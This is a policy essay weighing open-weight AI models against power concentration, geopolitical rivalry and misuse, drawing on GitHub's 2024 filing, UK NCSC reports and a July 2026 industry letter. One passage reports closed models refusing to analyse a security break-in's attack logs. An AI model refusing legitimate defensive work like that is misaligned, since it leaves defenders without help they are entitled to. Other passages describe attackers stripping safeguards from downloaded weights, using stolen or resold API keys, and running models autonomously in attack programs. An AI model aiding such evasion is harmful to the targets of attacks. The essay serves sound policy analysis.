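In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Widder, Whittaker and West conclude that openness alone "does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". The paper covers data, labour, software frameworks and computing power as well as models. They grant that the most open systems make some oversight and experimentation possible. But they add that large technology companies co-opted many older open source projects, and that talk of "open" AI often serves to concentrate power further.

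Linksvayer's own examples give this some support. PyTorch came from Meta, InterpretML from Microsoft and AIF360 from IBM. Developers trained the largest closed models, as well as the free ones, on the information commons.

Computing power is the clearest case. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, so running the model means buying or renting a server full of data-centre chips. A company that switches to running it on rented servers pays Moonshot less and a cloud provider more, and Microsoft is one of the biggest cloud providers. Distribution is concentrated too, since a company that already sells office software or hosts code can offer its AI to millions of existing users, as GitHub does with Copilot.

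Open weights increase competition between hosts and put pressure on sellers of closed models, but they do very little to increase competition in the markets for chips and data centres. GitHub's claim that open source lowers barriers for entrepreneurs "at every layer of the stack" is therefore too strong.

The supply of free models is also less secure than the price figures suggest. The ten highest-scoring open models in April all came from Chinese laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) modelled developers' choices using data from Hugging Face and estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Companies that publish models must therefore expect a longer-term return, and they may stop if it doesn't come. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of model weights, released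 Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an interface, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who has the older models can keep using them, but they quickly become outdated.

Linksvayer could fairly reply that his 2022 claim was comparative. He said AI would be even more concentrated without the commons, which is compatible with Widder and colleagues' conclusion that openness is not enough by itself. The AI Now Institute, which West helps to lead, argues that "meaningful openness" can challenge concentrated power as part of publicly supported AI. Linksvayer's 2025 proposal for publicly funded releases is similar, though the paper's summary lists the outcomes that matter as innovation, diffusion and safety, and omits competition.

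### Open models between rival states

At the end of the 2022 essay, Linksvayer asked how global open collaboration might "reduce the risks of runaway military competition or technological surprise", but he didn't say how it would work. One possible mechanism is that countries that can examine each other's systems have less reason to race and are less likely to be surprised by a new capability. But developers choose what to publish, and a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would keep its best military system secret even if its companies published their models.

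The opposing worry is that openness helps rivals catch up. *Unbundling AI Openness*, the law review article by Nobel and colleagues, warns that openness can save adversaries years of work and billions of dollars, and cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a rival to American systems. In 2026, though, the best models with published weights are Chinese, and American companies are adopting them, so published weights mostly carry technology from China to the United States. The American Action Forum, a think tank, thinks relying on Chinese models could harm American competitiveness and security, but it still favours keeping open models alongside closed ones.

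GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, have moved away from the hope in Linksvayer's question. In the 2024 filing, GitHub argued that open models help American competitiveness and foreign policy, partly because foreign censors would find them hard to block. The 2026 letter that Microsoft hosts also appeals to American leadership. A country will struggle to use the same model release both to reassure its rivals and to stay ahead of them.

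## Whether open weights increase misuse

Linksvayer and GitHub accept that publishing weights carries some risk. Tech Wire Asia paraphrased Linksvayer as acknowledging in the 2023 interview that open models are harder to regulate because they cannot easily be "pulled from the market". GitHub conceded in its 2024 filing that malicious use of such models "poses marginal risks of additional harm".

GitHub still opposed restrictions. It argued that regulators should count only the marginal risk of a release, and that the evidence in March 2024 didn't show enough marginal risk to justify limits. It also argued that a country that restricted its own developers would not stop criminals from using models released elsewhere. Finally, it said that as AI spreads, people learn what it can do and have more reason to protect themselves, which GitHub called societal resilience.

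NTIA, the agency that had asked for comments, mostly agreed. In July 2024 it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but it didn't rule out future restrictions and advised the government to keep collecting evidence.

### Which baseline to use

The best closed models are usually more capable than the open ones, so the comparison GitHub wanted makes almost any open release look harmless on capability alone. But a closed model's filters and monitoring may stop a criminal from using its capabilities, whereas people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. GitHub answered that filters and monitoring often miss misuse, especially requests for misinformation or malicious code. The fair baseline is therefore what criminals can actually get a closed model to do despite its safeguards.

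*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool sold on criminal forums that runs on stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to a closed model. Unlike a downloaded model, a stolen key can be cancelled once the company notices the theft.

A second problem is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten releases in a row each let fraudsters cheat 3% more people than the one before. No single release looks worth restricting, but after the tenth they are cheating 34% more people than at the start. GitHub told NTIA to compare models with other models, "not counterfactually as if no AI capability exists". That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether one group of volunteers should publish, since they can't undo what others have already put online, but it is a poor way for a government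 to decide whether releasing open weights is safe as a general practice.

### Waiting for proof

GitHub wanted evidence of harm before any restriction. Its critics can answer that publication is irreversible, which favours acting earlier. A developer loses six months of benefits by holding back a safe model for that long, but can never take back a dangerous one after publishing it. Published code can't be taken back either. The security company ThreatBook withdrew the open source version of CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for testing a network's defences, after attackers abused it. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), independent copies remain available.

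If three equivalent models are already online, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody. So the irreversibility of a release matters most for the first model with a dangerous ability, and even then only until somebody else publishes a similar one.

The evidence can also arrive late. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates in September 2026, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. A legislature that waited for that announcement would have been debating models that attackers already had on their own computers.

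### Models from abroad

GitHub's point about foreign releases is stronger now than in 2024, because the best open models are Chinese. If the United States forbade its own developers to publish weights, the Chinese models would stay online. A ban on American companies using them would do even less to prevent crime. Dario Amodei, who runs the closed-model developer Anthropic, made this point in July 2026: "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

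But the foreign supply partly depends on American decisions. Amodei argues that Chinese developers need American chips to match the best American models, and that they stay close through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If he is right, tighter controls on chips or distillation would slow the open models without any rule about publishing. He also thinks China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons, since they would threaten China too. This is more a hope than a plan, and he admits that safety testing would have to be global to be effective.

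Open models also lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. For misuse, hacking ability matters more than general ability, and Epoch AI estimates a wider gap in hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

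A lag like that doesn't prevent misuse, but it gives defenders who can use the better closed models some months to find and fix weaknesses first. The lag may not last. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon match Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber at hacking, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

### States, groups and individuals

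The filing treats states, other groups and individuals as separate kinds of malicious actor. GitHub argued that states can build powerful models from scratch, and that seeing what a closed model can do may be enough to prompt them to start. Other groups and individuals may not be able to build their own, so a published model could give them something they would otherwise lack. To judge how much it would help them, GitHub wanted assessors to consider all the steps needed to cause harm. Somebody building a weapon, for example, has to make a physical object, while a hacker can do everything at a keyboard.

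GitHub expected individuals to make many attempts at misuse, of very uneven quality, and thought these would help society adapt. It compared these individuals to independent researchers who report software flaws, whose reports make it harder for states to hoard the flaws for later attacks. The comparison is weak because a researcher reports a flaw so that somebody will fix it, while a thief keeps quiet about it and others learn of it only after a victim has been harmed.

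The claim about states is too broad as well. GitHub's examples were China and the United Arab Emirates, and most governments have far fewer resources. The NCSC forecast in 2025 that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced hacking, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. Even state-backed groups use ready-made tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a program that lets an AI model carry out an attack largely by itself.

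### Whether expertise is still scarce

The scarcity of machine learning expertise, which had reassured GitHub in 2024, was no longer much of a safeguard by 2026, because an attacker can run an unmodified model inside a program like Artex. The NCSC listed five similar programs and said such software was originally meant for authorised security testing.

Closed models have also helped unskilled attackers. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya on Anthropic's misuse data, describes low-skilled attackers working at the technical level of far more capable ones. Anthropic researchers expect that the most dangerous attackers will increasingly stand out by the software around the model, more than by the techniques they ask it about.

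GitHub made both points in this argument in 2024. It used the point about added software to argue for judging whole systems, and it warned against focusing too narrowly on people who fine-tune safeguards away. But it didn't apply either point to its own claim about expertise.

### What attackers used in 2026

The NCSC's November findings are the best official evidence on how criminals use open models. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs and greater speed and persistence largely to the hacking programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell illicit access to closed models. The programs search more thoroughly than a human attacker and learn immediately from failed attempts.

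The NCSC also reported that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, and that the programs are noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security services, similarly found that AI was speeding up familiar operations for both attackers and defenders, with little evidence of entirely new kinds of attack.

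This helps GitHub's case less than it might seem to. Many organisations neglect basic security, and a small shop that was once not worth a hacker's time may be worth attacking if automation means the attack takes little effort. Automation can therefore add a great deal of harm even if it only makes existing crimes easier to commit.

It is hard to measure how much of the rise is due to open weights, because the NCSC named open models and resold access together without giving a share for each. If the open models disappeared, some attackers would switch to resold access, but they would risk being cut off and might pay more. So open weights probably increase hacking, by an unknown amount. Anthropic's data can't settle the question, since the company sees only misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. In 2024 GitHub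 sensibly asked governments to collect crime statistics that would allow a comparison between open and closed models, and wanted AI incident databases to record which model was involved.

The 2024 judgement still looks right for the models of that year, but it is much harder to defend as a general rule. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026. The evaluation found that the model was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models released only a month or two earlier, but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

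### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders have benefited too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux project, which maintains the core of the free operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that AI was letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He was speaking of AI in general, so these gains can't all be attributed to open models.

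His colleague Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Attackers can let an AI agent loose on somebody else's network, but defenders can't yet rely on automated systems to protect their own.

A fix also doesn't protect users until they install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because Firefox is open source, the fixes were public before users had received the update. GitHub's argument about resilience relies on maintainers issuing patches quickly, but an attacker with a cheap model can now use a patch to find the flaw.

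The argument is weaker still for biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. His concern is based on reasoning rather than test results, and it assumes that the practical work is less of an obstacle than GitHub thought. But if he is even partly right, society can't build up resilience through many small attacks, because a single attack could be catastrophic.

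Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the altered models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and that in biology they were at most slightly more capable than existing open models. GitHub had asked for this sort of marginal comparison, and the results suggest that this release added little risk. They are much weaker evidence about the far stronger open models of late 2026.

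### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The argument became urgent on 17 July 2026, when Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. Moonshot claimed that the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and promised to publish its weights. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack, according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

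A week after the unveiling, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published the open letter that Microsoft hosts. Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although they mostly sell closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August, and the list has since grown to about 270. GitHub signed separately from its parent company. The list contains only organisations, so Linksvayer's own view of the letter is not on record.

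Besides opposing premature restrictions, the signatories asked Washington to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also asked officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter never mentions China or Moonshot.

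Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more outside testers will find more flaws. The break-in at Hugging Face that month is a good example for their case. Axios reports that the closed models had refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns.

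Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a reply on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter's claims that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give customers more control. But he thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more than defenders.

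He asked for three narrower policies instead: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt, so the volunteers could probably publish their language model without testing it.

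Nearly everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and companies that build products on other people's models want those models to be cheap. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to check Amodei's claims, but the company argued against the ban, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted protection.

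### Testing before release

GitHub's 2024 filing is closer to Amodei's position on testing than the letter GitHub signed two years later. In the filing, GitHub asked for official thresholds and supported evaluations before release that could lead developers to withhold a model. For "paradigm-shifting" models, it suggested staged release, in which a developer offers limited access before publishing the weights. The letter mentions neither thresholds nor staged release, and it presents testing mainly as something outsiders can do once they have the weights.

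However, the filing left the decision to developers. Amodei would make the test compulsory, which seems necessary if the main worry is a careless developer. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a useful test would also have to measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

Kimi K3 had something like a staged release. Moonshot offered it as a service from 17 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Ten days is very little time for outsiders to study a new model, and there is no sign that Moonshot intended the gap as a safety measure.

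GitHub also never proposed a threshold. A relative one, such as "no more dangerous than existing models", would rise with every release. A fixed one would require naming a specific ability, such as turning a newly published browser fix into a working attack. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can already do that.
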